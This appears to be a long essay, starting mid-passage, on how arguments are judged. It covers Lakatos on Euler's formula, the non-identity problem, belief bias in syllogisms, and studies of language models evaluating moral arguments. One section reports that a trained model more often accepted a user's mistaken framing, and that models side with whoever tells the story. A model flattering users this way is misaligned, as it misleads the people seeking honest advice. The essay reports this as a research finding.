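2. Draw a diagonal across each face that isn't a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the result stays the same. There are now 10 triangles, and 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
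3. Remove the triangles one at a time, working from the outside. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one corner. Neither changes the result.
4. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. So the network gives 1, and the cube, with its missing face restored, gives 2.

The pupils soon find a fault in step 3. Removing the outside triangles in a careless order can break the network in two, and the removal that breaks it takes away two edges but no corner. This is an objection only to the proof, since the formula is still true of the cube. *Uma prova elementar da fórmula de Euler usando o método de Cauchy* (2020) deals with Lakatos's example by allowing one more way to remove a triangle.

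Other objections are to the formula itself. Simon Lhuilier published the first two below in 1812–13. He got the idea for the hollow cube from a friend's mineral collection, in which some crystals contained others.

| Solid | V − E + F |
|---|---|
| Cube with a cube-shaped hole inside | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 |
| Picture frame made of four bars with mitred corners | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 |
| Two triangular pyramids that share one edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 |
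| Small cube standing in the middle of a larger cube's top | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 |

### Ways of answering a counterexample

*Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) lists six responses that Lakatos distinguished. The simplest is to give up the formula. Another, which he called *monster-barring*, is to deny that the counterexample is a polyhedron. One pupil says that the hollow cube isn't one because it has two surfaces, whereas a polyhedron is a single surface. The pupil adds a clause to the definition each time a new counterexample turns up. Ernest de Jonquières argued this way in 1890. Taken to its limit, the method defines a polyhedron as anything that fits the formula, as Richard Baltzer suggested in 1860. The formula then can't fail, but it no longer provides any information about solids.

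*Mathematical Monsters* (2019) contrasts this with *monster-adjustment*, which accepts the solid as a polyhedron but redescribes it so that it fits. For example, one star-shaped solid gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 if its faces are twelve five-pointed stars, but 32 − 90 + 60 = 2 if each visible triangle is a separate face. Louis Poinsot counted the stars as faces in 1809 and the triangles in 1858.

A more cautious mathematician restricts the theorem. Lhuilier listed exceptions, but his list missed the joined pyramids, which another mathematician noticed twenty years later. A safer restriction is to claim the formula only for *convex* polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. But this leaves out many dented solids that fit the formula and doesn't explain why the proof works when it does.

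Lakatos preferred to look for the step at which the proof breaks down. The picture frame and the hollow cube both fail at step 1, because nobody can stretch them flat after removing a face. So the theorem should cover only solids that can be stretched flat in this way. The small cube on the larger one passes that test but fails at step 2. The face around its base is a ring, and a single cut from the outer edge to the inner one doesn't divide a ring in two. The theorem therefore needs a second condition, that any diagonal divides a face into two pieces. (A solid can also fit the formula by luck. Without the mitre lines, the frame's front and back are rings. It then fails both conditions, but 16 − 24 + 10 = 2.)

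These conditions don't require flat faces or straight edges. A globe with a political map on it meets them, as long as no country or sea is ring-shaped, although nobody before Cauchy would have called a globe a polyhedron. Lakatos called a concept that arises in this way *proof-generated*. He never defined the term exactly, and *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2013) takes it to mean a definition that mathematicians need in order to prove a particular conjecture they value.

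The later parts of Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* explain the picture frame as well. Take two C-shaped blocks, each of which gives 2, so that together they give 4. Gluing them at one end makes two faces disappear and leaves 2. (The corners and edges that merge are equal in number, so they cancel out.) Gluing the other ends makes two more faces disappear and leaves 0, and the result is a frame. Each further hole lowers the number by another 2, so a solid with h holes through it gives

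V − E + F = 2 − 2h,

as long as it has one connected surface and no ring-shaped faces. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces, which give 2 each. The two counterexamples that seemed to refute Euler's formula are now ordinary cases of a more general one.

### Was the original theorem false?

One of Lakatos's pupils argues that the picture frame did not refute the formula. On this view, those who excluded such counterexamples as "monsters" had kept the old concept of a polyhedron, and their critics had stretched it without noticing. In the old sense, "all polyhedra fit the formula" and "the picture frame doesn't" are both true. *Looking backward* (2017) partly supports this view. It interprets Euler's phrase "solid enclosed by plane surfaces" as meaning a convex polyhedron and credits Adrien-Marie Legendre with a complete proof in 1794.

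Lakatos admits in a footnote that the pupil's account is historically false, and he points out that Euler's own paper includes a drawing of a dented solid. *Mathematical Monsters* concludes that mathematicians came to realise they hadn't really understood what a polyhedron was. Mathematicians in 1750 probably had a clear idea of cubes and pyramids but no settled view about picture frames, in which case there may be no answer to whether a frame was a polyhedron then.

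### How much mathematics develops like this?

Feferman (1981), in *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, objects that Lakatos worked out only two cases in detail. The other one is a theorem Cauchy published in 1821. Suppose we add up infinitely many functions whose graphs have no jumps, and the running total approaches a limit at every point. Cauchy argued that the graph of the limit has no jumps either. But the limit of sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − … does jump, and Cauchy already knew this series. In 1847 Philipp Seidel found the hidden assumption. The proof requires a single number of terms that brings the total close to its limit at every point, but Cauchy had assumed only that each point has such a number, which could differ from point to point. The misplaced quantifier in Hales's formal theorem about packing was the same kind of mistake. Seidel's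 stronger condition, now called uniform convergence, is another proof-generated concept.

The logician Feferman thinks that much of mathematics didn't develop in the way Lakatos described. Group theory and linear algebra organised large amounts of material, and neither arose from a refuted proof. Number theorists have criticised one another's proofs since Euclid without questioning what the positive integers are. Lakatos dated his method to 1847, which leaves most of the history of mathematics unexplained. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), a blog post, makes a similar complaint about recent work. Its writer had taken part in long discussions about how to generalise the concept of a smooth space, and says that they didn't follow Lakatos's pattern at all.

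These objections show that the pattern isn't universal, but they are weaker against the claim that it sometimes occurs. Lakatos can also accept that finished, axiomatic mathematics looks different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he saw watertight deductions as the end-points, perhaps temporary, of a process that makes vague concepts more precise.

Feferman also argues that ordinary logic can describe the same cases. Someone conjectures that every A is B, a counterexample shows that the proof assumed C without stating it, and the improved theorem is that every A that is also C is B. This pattern fits uniform convergence very well, but it fits polyhedra less well because the political globe is C and B without being an A in the original sense.

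His last complaint is that nothing in Lakatos's method is specific to mathematics, so it could describe any rational way of reaching convictions. If he is right, the method should work on a moral principle.

### Does every wrong act harm someone?

Many people find it plausible that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls this the person-affecting intuition. It works well for theft and assault. Derek Parfit, whose argument about populations leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, described a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child now. She is so young that she gives the child a bad start in life, though the life is worth living. If she waited several years, she would have a different child, from a different egg and sperm, and could give that child a better start. Suppose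 the first child's life would be worth 60, the second's 80, and nobody else is affected:

1. An act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. If the girl had waited, the child she has now would never have existed. Its life is worth living, so she hasn't made it worse off.
3. So having the child now isn't wrong.

Most readers think the girl has a moral reason to wait. The same problem arises for governments. Environmental policies gradually affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two, different people will exist under a reckless policy than would have existed under a careful one. If those born under the reckless policy have lives worth living, it hasn't made them worse off, however badly it has damaged the planet. This *non-identity problem* became well known in the early 1980s through the work of Parfit, James Woodward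 and Gregory Kavka.

Other philosophers have tried most of the moves in Lakatos's classroom. Thomas Schwartz, David Heyd and David Boonin accept the odd verdict that such choices wrong nobody and, other things being equal, aren't wrong. This resembles monster-barring because it denies that the supposed counterexample is a wrong act. Someone who simply defined "wrong" as "harmful" would be making Baltzer's move, but these three don't rely on a definition. Boonin argued in a 2014 book that every other solution requires giving up something even more plausible than the belief that these choices are wrong.

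Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman redefine harm. This is closer to recounting the faces of the star. In Shiffrin's example, a rich man drops gold from a plane as a gift and breaks someone's arm. The victim is better off overall but is still harmed. On this view, harming someone means putting them in a bad condition, such as pain or disability, whether or not they would otherwise have been better off. The girl therefore harms her child if the bad start involves conditions like these.

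The difficulty is that every life includes some pain, so every parent harms every child. Shiffrin accepts that having children always raises a moral problem. Harman replies that the good things in a life usually justify the harm, but not when the parent could have had a different child with similar benefits and without the harm. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on comparing two possible children, which the person-affecting principle was supposed to avoid.

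Parfit separated choices in which the same people will exist either way from choices in which they won't. Restricting the principle to the first kind removes the counterexample, and a short proof shows why this is the right place to draw the line. It borrows a premise from utilitarians, that an act is wrong only if some alternative would have produced more total welfare:

1. Suppose an act is wrong. By the premise, some alternative would have produced more total welfare.
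2. Suppose the same people exist either way.
3. If the act left none of them worse off than the alternative would have, its total would be at least as high. So it leaves someone worse off.

The argument fails at step 2 when applied to the girl's choice. Having the child now lowers the total from 80 to 60 without making anyone worse off, because the 60 and the 80 belong to different people. The guilty lemma is the assumption that the same people exist whichever choice she makes.

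The restricted principle doesn't tell the girl what to do, so some philosophers want a new concept that covers her case too. In 1984 Parfit concluded that the correct theory would not be about what is bad *for* people. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some impersonal theories immediately lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit's *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017) tries a wider idea of benefit, in which someone can benefit from being brought into existence even though never existing wouldn't have been worse for them. The girl would then benefit a child more by waiting. Parfit's principle considers both the total benefit and how much each person gets, and gives large benefits to individuals more weight than tiny ones spread over a vast population. Like the general formula for polyhedra, it covers both old and new cases, but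 nobody can derive its weights the way gluing two blocks together yields 2 − 2h.

### Choosing a concept on purpose

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. He wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, precise, fruitful and as simple as possible. Zoologists explicated "fish" when they stopped counting whales as fish. Lakatos objected to treating clarification as a step that comes before research. Mathematicians replaced the vague idea of a tunnel through a solid because they were trying to prove and refute formulas about tunnels, not to clarify the word. Similarly, much of the recent pressure to redefine "harm" came from cases like Parfit's.

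P. F. Strawson complained that explication changes the subject. Someone who asks whether the girl harms her child, and is told that she does in a new sense of "harm", could fairly reply that they were asking about the old one. Philosophers who practise *conceptual engineering*, the deliberate revision of concepts, answer that the old concept may not be worth keeping. Sally Haslanger asks which concepts of gender and race would be most useful in fighting injustice. In 2012 Ben Bradley argued that no account of harm does everything philosophers want from one, and that moral theory should do without the concept. Lakatos's pupils end up treating "polyhedron" in much the same way, when one says that the proofs have swallowed the original concept.

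A mathematician can usually show that a new concept is useful. *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2025) gives the example of trying to cover a chessboard with 31 dominoes after two diagonally opposite corners have been removed. Testing every arrangement could take a very long time, but colouring the squares in the usual way shows that it can't be done. Each domino covers one square of each colour, and the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The formula 2 − 2h also predicts results for new solids. A frame with two holes should give −2, which anyone can check by building one and counting its vertices, edges and faces.

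Philosophers can also test a new concept of harm on new cases, such as surgeons who cut people open to save their lives. A definition that rescues the principle in the girl's case but implies that every surgeon does wrong is no better than one of the monster-barrer's extra clauses. But philosophers can't settle the answer by counting. If two people disagree about whether ordinary parents harm their children, one may think Shiffrin's concept has been refuted, while the other thinks it has led to a discovery.

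### When only one concept can guide the decision

Mathematicians who don't want to count picture frames as polyhedra can keep Euler's theorem for convex polyhedra, and those who study frames will agree with it, because 2 − 2h is 2 when h is 0. Moral philosophers can, to some extent, separate meanings of "harm" in the same way. If harm₁ means making someone worse off than they would have been, and harm₂ means putting someone in a bad condition, everyone can agree that the girl doesn't harm₁ her child and may well harm₂ it. But this distinction doesn't settle whether she should wait or which environmental policy a government should choose.

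The Supreme Court of California faced this choice in 1982 in *Turpin v. Sortini*, a case brought for a girl born deaf. Her parents said that they would not have conceived her if a specialist had correctly diagnosed her older sister's hereditary deafness. The court refused general damages for being born deaf, because it saw no rational way to compare that with not being born, but it allowed the girl to claim the extra costs of treatment and training. She would probably have received nothing under harm₁ alone, and might have received more under harm₂.

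### Holding the meanings still

A checker needs each word to mean the same thing throughout an argument. Suppose someone argues that an act that harms nobody isn't wrong, that the girl's choice harms nobody, and that it therefore isn't wrong. A proof assistant with a single symbol for "harms" will confirm that this argument is valid. If the symbol means harm₁, the second premise is true, but the girl's case casts doubt on the first. If it means harm₂, the first premise is more plausible, but the second may be false. A reader who finds both premises convincing may be switching between the two meanings. Giving each meaning its own symbol exposes the switch, because an argument that uses harm₂ in the first premise and harm₁ in the second is invalid.

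People can revise a concept between checks but not during one. Lakatos's teacher says that a counterexample is an objective criticism only if both sides agree on what the terms mean. Proof assistants enforce part of this rule. If someone widens the definition of "polyhedron" in a Lean file, Lean has to recheck the proofs that depend on it and rejects any that no longer work. Lean doesn't check whether the wider definition is an improvement, or whether it still matches what people meant by the word.

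When a proof fails after such a change, people can also learn which assumption they had been relying on. Philosophers discussed right and wrong for more than two thousand years before cases like Parfit's drew attention to the assumption that the same people will exist whatever we do. Anyone can now confirm in a minute that the three-line proof depends on that assumption.

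## How well do people and AI models judge arguments?

People often misjudge whether a three-line argument is valid, even though it takes only a minute to check. When psychologists ask whether a conclusion follows from some premises, people's answers depend heavily on whether they already believe the conclusion, an effect called *belief bias*.

### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested 24 students at an English polytechnic. They used syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about three kinds of thing. This one is valid:

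1. No cigarettes are inexpensive.
2. Some addictive things are inexpensive.
3. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout gives another valid argument, but its conclusion, that some cigarettes are not addictive, is hard to believe. Swapping them only in the premises leaves the conclusion believable but makes the argument invalid, because the premises would then allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette.

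Each student judged four arguments, one of each kind, inside passages of about 80 words. The instructions were to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. These are the shares who said yes:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

When the conclusion was believable, the students accepted invalid arguments as often as valid ones. They were right only 27% of the time when a valid argument had an unbelievable conclusion or an invalid argument had a believable one.

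These figures are rough, since each rests on 24 answers. In two further experiments, with 64 and 32 students, the students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about two-thirds of the time, even when the instructions stressed logic more. The students didn't divide neatly into logical and illogical people. In the last experiment, everyone judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one of them, nine accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected it, eight accepted the other.

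In the table, students could tell valid arguments from invalid ones only when they disbelieved the conclusion. Many psychologists therefore thought that disbelief makes people reason more carefully. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues revised this view in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2018), after reanalysing 22 studies with 993 participants. In their model, a reader accepts an argument if it seems strong enough. They found that believable conclusions made people more willing to accept an argument but generally didn't change how well they told valid from invalid, though the effect of belief varied with reasoning ability. If this holds for moral arguments, readers who dislike Singer's conclusion can follow his logic as well as anyone, but are more likely to say that it fails.

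The bias also appears with conclusions people care about. In the four studies in *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023), people's politics affected their judgements of political syllogisms but not of others, and paying them for correct answers didn't help. Jarrett, writing for the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which people's attitudes to abortion affected whether they judged arguments about abortion to be valid.

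Group discussion helps people judge some arguments but not others. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, gave eight syllogisms to 239 Argentinian students. Half worked alone, and half worked in groups of three to five that had to agree on each answer. The groups judged 81% of the valid arguments correctly, compared with 68% for students working alone. But on the two invalid arguments with believable conclusions, the groups got an average of 0.99 right, compared with 1.22 for students working alone. In a second study, with 115 students, groups again did no better on these. Perhaps group members don't look hard for flaws in an argument when they all agree with its conclusion.

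### Mathematicians judging a short proof

Research mathematicians have far more practice at checking arguments than these students, but they sometimes disagree too. Matthew Inglis, Keith Weber and two colleagues showed 109 of them a short calculus proof, and described the results in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013). In outline, the proof was:

1. If k is not −1, the integral of xᵏ is (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1), plus a constant.
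2. As k approaches −1, this expression approaches ln x, the natural logarithm of x.
3. So the integral of 1/x is ln x, plus a constant.

The theorem is true, but step 3 assumes that the integral of a limit equals the limit of the integrals. That assumption sometimes fails, as Cauchy's assumption about infinite sums did. It holds here, and a few more lines would prove it.

About a quarter of the mathematicians judged the proof valid and the rest judged it invalid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it an objection that other mathematicians had raised, and most of them didn't change their minds. So they had a different standard for how much a proof may leave out, and hadn't simply overlooked the gap.

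Weber and Jennifer Czocher later asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians largely agreed that the ordinary proofs were valid, but they were divided over an argument that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer. They also expected other mathematicians to disagree with them about those two.

These results weaken the contrast between mathematics and ethics a little. When mathematicians call an informal proof valid, they partly mean that it is complete enough, and they don't all agree on how complete it must be. But the critics of the calculus proof could point to the step they objected to, and adding the missing lines would satisfy both sides. Lean's kernel would reject step 3 until someone added them. Singer can't end his dispute with John Arthur this way, because no additional lines would derive his principle from premises Arthur accepts.

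### Can language models tell valid from invalid?

In 2024, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reported that an argument's subject matter affects how both people and language models reason. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. In one invalid syllogism, the premises were that all things with an engine need oil and that cars need oil, and the conclusion was that cars have engines. On average, the models scored 10.8 percentage points higher when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The difference was under 2 points for the best models and 46.9 points for the worst.

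Belief may not explain all of the large differences. Half the syllogisms used made-up words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and Poddar and colleagues counted their conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments on which logic and belief "agree" are invalid, but only 20 of the 78 on which they "conflict". A model that always answered "invalid" would therefore show a difference of 52 points without having any beliefs about the world. The small differences are easier to interpret, because a model that gets nearly everything right can have little bias from belief or towards answering "invalid".

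Models can also find structural faults in longer arguments. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, used 112 short texts whose arguments people had already diagrammed, linking each claim to the claims that support or attack it. They planted faults in copies of the diagrams, such as a link to a claim that didn't exist or a circle of claims that support each other. A Gemini model found 96% to 100% of each type of fault.

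However, the model reported faults in 11 of the 112 correct diagrams. When given the same correct diagram three times, it gave inconsistent verdicts in 6% of cases. It repeatedly mistook an exception that blocks an argument for support. A simple program found every planted fault, raised no false alarms and took about a thousandth of a second per diagram. The diagrams were small, with three to ten claims each. The test covered only their structure, so a diagram of Singer's argument would pass whether or not his principle is true.

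### Rewarding a model for good moral arguments

A moral argument can be valid and well organised but still bad. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to reward moral arguments for more than validity and organisation, hoping that a model that argued better would also judge better. Their October 2026 study used the 156 dilemmas from novels that had passed the Z3 check, so the model couldn't escape a dilemma by fulfilling both duties. But the formulas treat each duty as absolute, so they don't specify which duty matters more.

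They trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4, with about 4 billion parameters, by holding tournaments:

1. The model receives a dilemma and one of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism, and writes eight arguments that resolve the dilemma according to that theory.
2. The same model compares all 28 pairs of arguments and picks the better one in each. It judges every pair twice, in both orders, and the pair counts as a tie if the winner changes.
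3. A formula turns the results into a score for each argument and subtracts a penalty for length.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write arguments like those with high scores.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared the model with human raters on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments before relying on it as a judge. In about a third of the pairs, the model called a tie or changed its pick when the two arguments were swapped. In the rest, it picked the argument the raters preferred 78.5% of the time. Agreement was 93% where the raters had a strong preference and 55%, close to chance, where they had almost none. The model was told to consider whether the premises were worthy of belief, but nothing outside the model checked its answers. The reward therefore measures something close to what raters like in an argument, and they may like arguments with false premises.

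They then tested the trained model on dilemmas, requests for advice and fables it hadn't seen in training:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options change places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, whichever side that is | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

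The order of the options doesn't affect which one is right, so the first result is an improvement. But a model can be consistent and still wrong, like the rule about people born on a Tuesday. Someone might ask how to make their sister apologise for leaving a party early, when she had done nothing wrong. A model that accepts this framing will give advice on getting the apology. After training, the model accepted such framings more often.

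The framing figures are unreliable because the model scored its own replies. A larger Gemma model classified 54.3% of the same replies as accepting the user's framing before training and 58.6% after. The rate rose under both models' scoring, but their totals differ too much for us to estimate how common the problem is from either.

Training also made the model use "must" and "should" more, and "because" and "although" less. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts does so in the easiest way, by starting from whatever premises the user has supplied. A test without any training fits this explanation, since putting four well-chosen examples in the prompt cut the order effect to 2.1% but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29%.

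These results come from one small model, trained once in each version of the experiment, and no person rated the arguments it wrote after training. A larger model might behave differently. When the larger Gemma judged the human-written arguments, it left only 11% of pairs undecided, though it agreed with the raters barely more often on the rest. Only the fables test has a clear answer key, and that key records what each fable teaches, not whether the lesson is true, so a model can correctly match the tortoise and the hare with "slow and steady wins the race" even if the lesson is false.

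### Scoring models against philosophers' checklists

The MoReBench benchmark uses a different standard. For each dilemma, professional philosophers wrote a checklist of points a good analysis should cover, and an AI judge decides which of them a model's answer includes. Leading models did surprisingly badly. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) thought this was unfair because the models weren't asked to list everything relevant, as the philosophers were, but only to write an answer. So they had models write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas and used the same AI judge to compare these with the philosophers' checklists.

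| Model | Philosophers' points covered by the model's answer | Covered by the model's own checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (a small model) | 54% | 86% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than the original scores suggested. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' checklists broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those checklists to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

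The results show that models can list most of what philosophers consider relevant. But this measure doesn't penalise irrelevant points, so a model could score 100% by listing every point it can generate. That may be why a small model does about as well as the leading ones. Listing considerations is also the easier part of moral reasoning. Amara and Tom could write identical checklists for the ventilator case, with the years each patient would gain and the order in which the patients arrived, and still disagree about who should get the ventilator.

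### Can a model defend its verdict?

In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 ambiguous dilemmas without an answer key and accepted any verdict the model could defend. An AI judge first identified the type of argument the model used, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule. Each type comes with standard critical questions, which the judge adapted to the dilemma. Two AI judges then scored the model's replies on whether the claims were reasonable to believe, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

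A defence failed if it got the lowest mark on any criterion, and 18% of them did. Failure rates ranged from 1% for GPT-5.4 to 51% for Llama 3.3 and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The replies were nearly always relevant, and their claims were usually reasonable. Most failures were for giving too little support. The replies contradicted themselves outright or abandoned the original argument in only 2% of cases.

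The two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on whether a defence had failed 89.6% of the time, but they would have agreed about 70% of the time if each had failed 18% of defences at random. Both judges were also among the models tested. This doesn't seem to explain Claude's bad result, since GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences for insufficient support about as often as Claude did.

The weaker defences contained more words expressing doubt. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't distinguish a model that avoids a hard question from one that rightly concedes a point. In the DeepMind tournament, too, arguments that used "must" and "should" more often tended to win. AI judges may therefore reward confidence, which would be a poor guide in dilemmas chosen because the right answer is unclear.

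Even a perfect judge of such defences couldn't determine which moral principle is true, because Amara and Tom could each answer every question about their own principle without contradicting themselves, and both would get full marks.

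## Is a good moral argument easier to recognise than to find?

People can often recognise a valid derivation, a missing consideration or a plausible premise that they wouldn't have thought of themselves. According to the no-gap argument, judging a moral argument is as hard as finding one, because people have no procedure for checking moral premises. This overstates the difficulty of most of what a judge does, but the argument is much stronger for premises that people still dispute after understanding them.

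### Programs that halt and arguments that are sound

Many people expect judging something to be easier than producing it. Jan Leike works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match without being able to play that well, and that choosing a smartphone is much easier than building one. He allows that there are exceptions.

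John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people generalise too quickly from the P versus NP problem. NP contains only problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so checking looks easy there. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints the number 1 and stops. But no method can tell, for every program, whether it halts. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs the method on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction.

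One commenter replied that a customer who asks for a program that halts can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt. Another said that verifying a solution means checking a proof of it, and that Wentworth's programmer hadn't supplied one. The thread's best example is a *semiprime*, a product of two primes, such as 30,031. With a number hundreds of digits long, the person who multiplied the primes knows that it is a semiprime, but someone who sees only the product may have no practical way to tell. If the first person passes on the two primes, the second can easily check the claim. So how hard an answer is to judge depends partly on what is supplied with it. Someone who proves a theorem can supply the proof, but nobody knows what someone who proposes a moral premise could supply to settle whether it is true.

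Wentworth's example also shows a problem with the no-gap argument's first step, that a good moral argument is a sound one. By that standard, good moral arguments are as easy to write as programs that halt. "Burning babies for fun is wrong, so burning babies for fun is wrong" is valid and has a true premise. On a disputed question, someone can write both "people ought to give as much as Singer thinks, so they ought to" and "people have no duty to give that much, so they have no such duty". If the question has an answer, one of these arguments is sound, and writing it took no effort, but telling which one is sound is as hard as answering the question.

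Nobody would call either argument good, because neither gives someone who doubts the conclusion a reason to accept it. The first step should also require premises that such a person could have reason to accept. Arguments like that are much harder to find, which leaves more room for a gap between the difficulty of finding one and the difficulty of recognising it.

### Four things to check

A judge has to check at least four things, and the costs of producing and judging are different for each:

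| What the judge checks | In mathematics | In ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow? | Very hard to produce, and cheap to check if the proof is formal | Can be hard to produce, and is usually cheap to check if people agree on a logic |
| Do the words mean what they should? | Definitions can take a lot of work, but specialists largely agree on whether they are right | Definitions are easy to propose, but people may never agree on them |
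| Are the premises true? | Axioms can take decades to judge, but few mathematicians have to judge them | Premises are often easy to state, and the disputed ones are very hard to judge |
| Is anything missing? | A complete formal proof has no missing steps | A complete list is hard to produce, but a particular omission is easy to recognise |

Validity can take a lot of work to check, even in mathematics. *LLM verification* (2025) lists the soundness of a human-written proof among the things that are hard to verify, and suggests asking a language model to produce a Lean proof as well. Short moral arguments take less work to check. The mere addition argument, for example, is much easier to check than it was to find. Its premises are not especially unusual, and the hard part was seeing what they imply together. This counts against the no-gap argument's third step, that the difficulty of a moral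 argument lies in its premises.

Checking whether a formal statement matches the intended question is harder to hand over to a machine. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) discusses an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry. It predicts that formal proof will matter more because informal review by experts won't keep up with such arguments. But it also suggests that knowing what a human wants may be inseparable from being human. If so, people will still have to decide whether a formal question is the one they meant to ask.

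*AI for AI for epistemics* asks how anyone could tell whether a conceptual clarification really clarifies something or is merely satisfying. Suppose someone tries to clarify Singer's principle by defining a sacrifice as having "comparable moral importance" if the giver loses at least as much happiness as the recipient gains. This makes the principle much more exact. But a reader who thinks that breaking a promise matters apart from its effect on happiness will immediately see that the definition leaves promises out, even if they can't write a better one. So people can recognise some bad definitions more easily than they can find good ones, but a definition that survives the obvious objections could still be wrong.

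A commenter on Wentworth's post observes that a specific problem in a computer program is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, but that it is much harder to confirm that there are no problems at all. The same is true of omissions in a moral argument. Suppose Amara argues for giving the ventilator to the younger patient, and forgets to mention that a colleague has already promised it to the older one. Tom can point this out in one sentence, and Amara will see that it is relevant, even if it doesn't change her mind. But neither of them can be sure that they have thought of everything. One new fact can make a plausible moral premise false, whereas nothing outside a complete formal proof can make the proof invalid.

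Wentworth thinks people find reviewing papers easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. If missing a mistake carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. A commenter replied that if making a mistake carried the same penalty, nobody would be competent to write papers either. That seems right, so a fair comparison has to hold authors and reviewers to the same standard. Few people could list every consideration in a hard moral case, but many could add one to somebody else's list. Language models can also suggest additions, since they list most of the points that philosophers do.

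The no-gap argument's second step, that people can check only validity in ethics, is too strong, because they can also check premises to some extent. They can look for contradictions, try a principle on clear cases, and see whether independent arguments lead to it. These tests rule out many bad premises, but they don't settle whether to accept Amara's principle or Tom's.

### Hard to think of, easy to accept

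The fourth step of the no-gap argument is that if people have no procedure for checking a premise, judging whether it is true is as hard as finding a true one. One reply is that mathematicians have no procedure for checking axioms, so this step would imply that recognising a true axiom is as hard as finding one.

A supporter of the no-gap argument can accept that, since the axiom of choice was easier to propose than to judge. So the reply doesn't refute the fourth step, but it does show that the gap is large in mathematics because mathematicians agree about axioms. Moral philosophers have a similar gap wherever they agree on premises, but they have to argue about their premises much more often than mathematicians do.

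A moral premise can be hard to think of but easy to accept once someone states it. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, gives an example in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. People used to argue that women should be kept out of certain professions because women didn't want to enter them. Shulman replies that if this were true, the ban would have no point. His premise, that there is no need to forbid something nobody wants to do, is easy to accept and defeats the argument for the ban.

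That premise is more about rules than about right and wrong, but there are moral examples too. In 1984 Parfit proposed that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This principle applies to his case of a fourteen-year-old girl who has a child now when she could have waited and had a different child. Philosophers had little reason to formulate such a principle until someone noticed how often our choices affect who will exist. Most readers of the girl's case find the principle plausible within a minute, without any procedure for checking it.

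However, people also find false premises easy to accept. Shulman mentions the divine right of kings, the doctrine that monarchs rule by God's mandate. Many educated people accepted it, and scholars paid by monarchs wrote in its defence. Some two thousand years earlier, Plato had already raised a serious difficulty for basing morality on divine commands by asking whether an act is right because the gods approve of it, or whether they approve of it because it is right. A reader who judged the doctrine by how readily people accepted it would have got it wrong.

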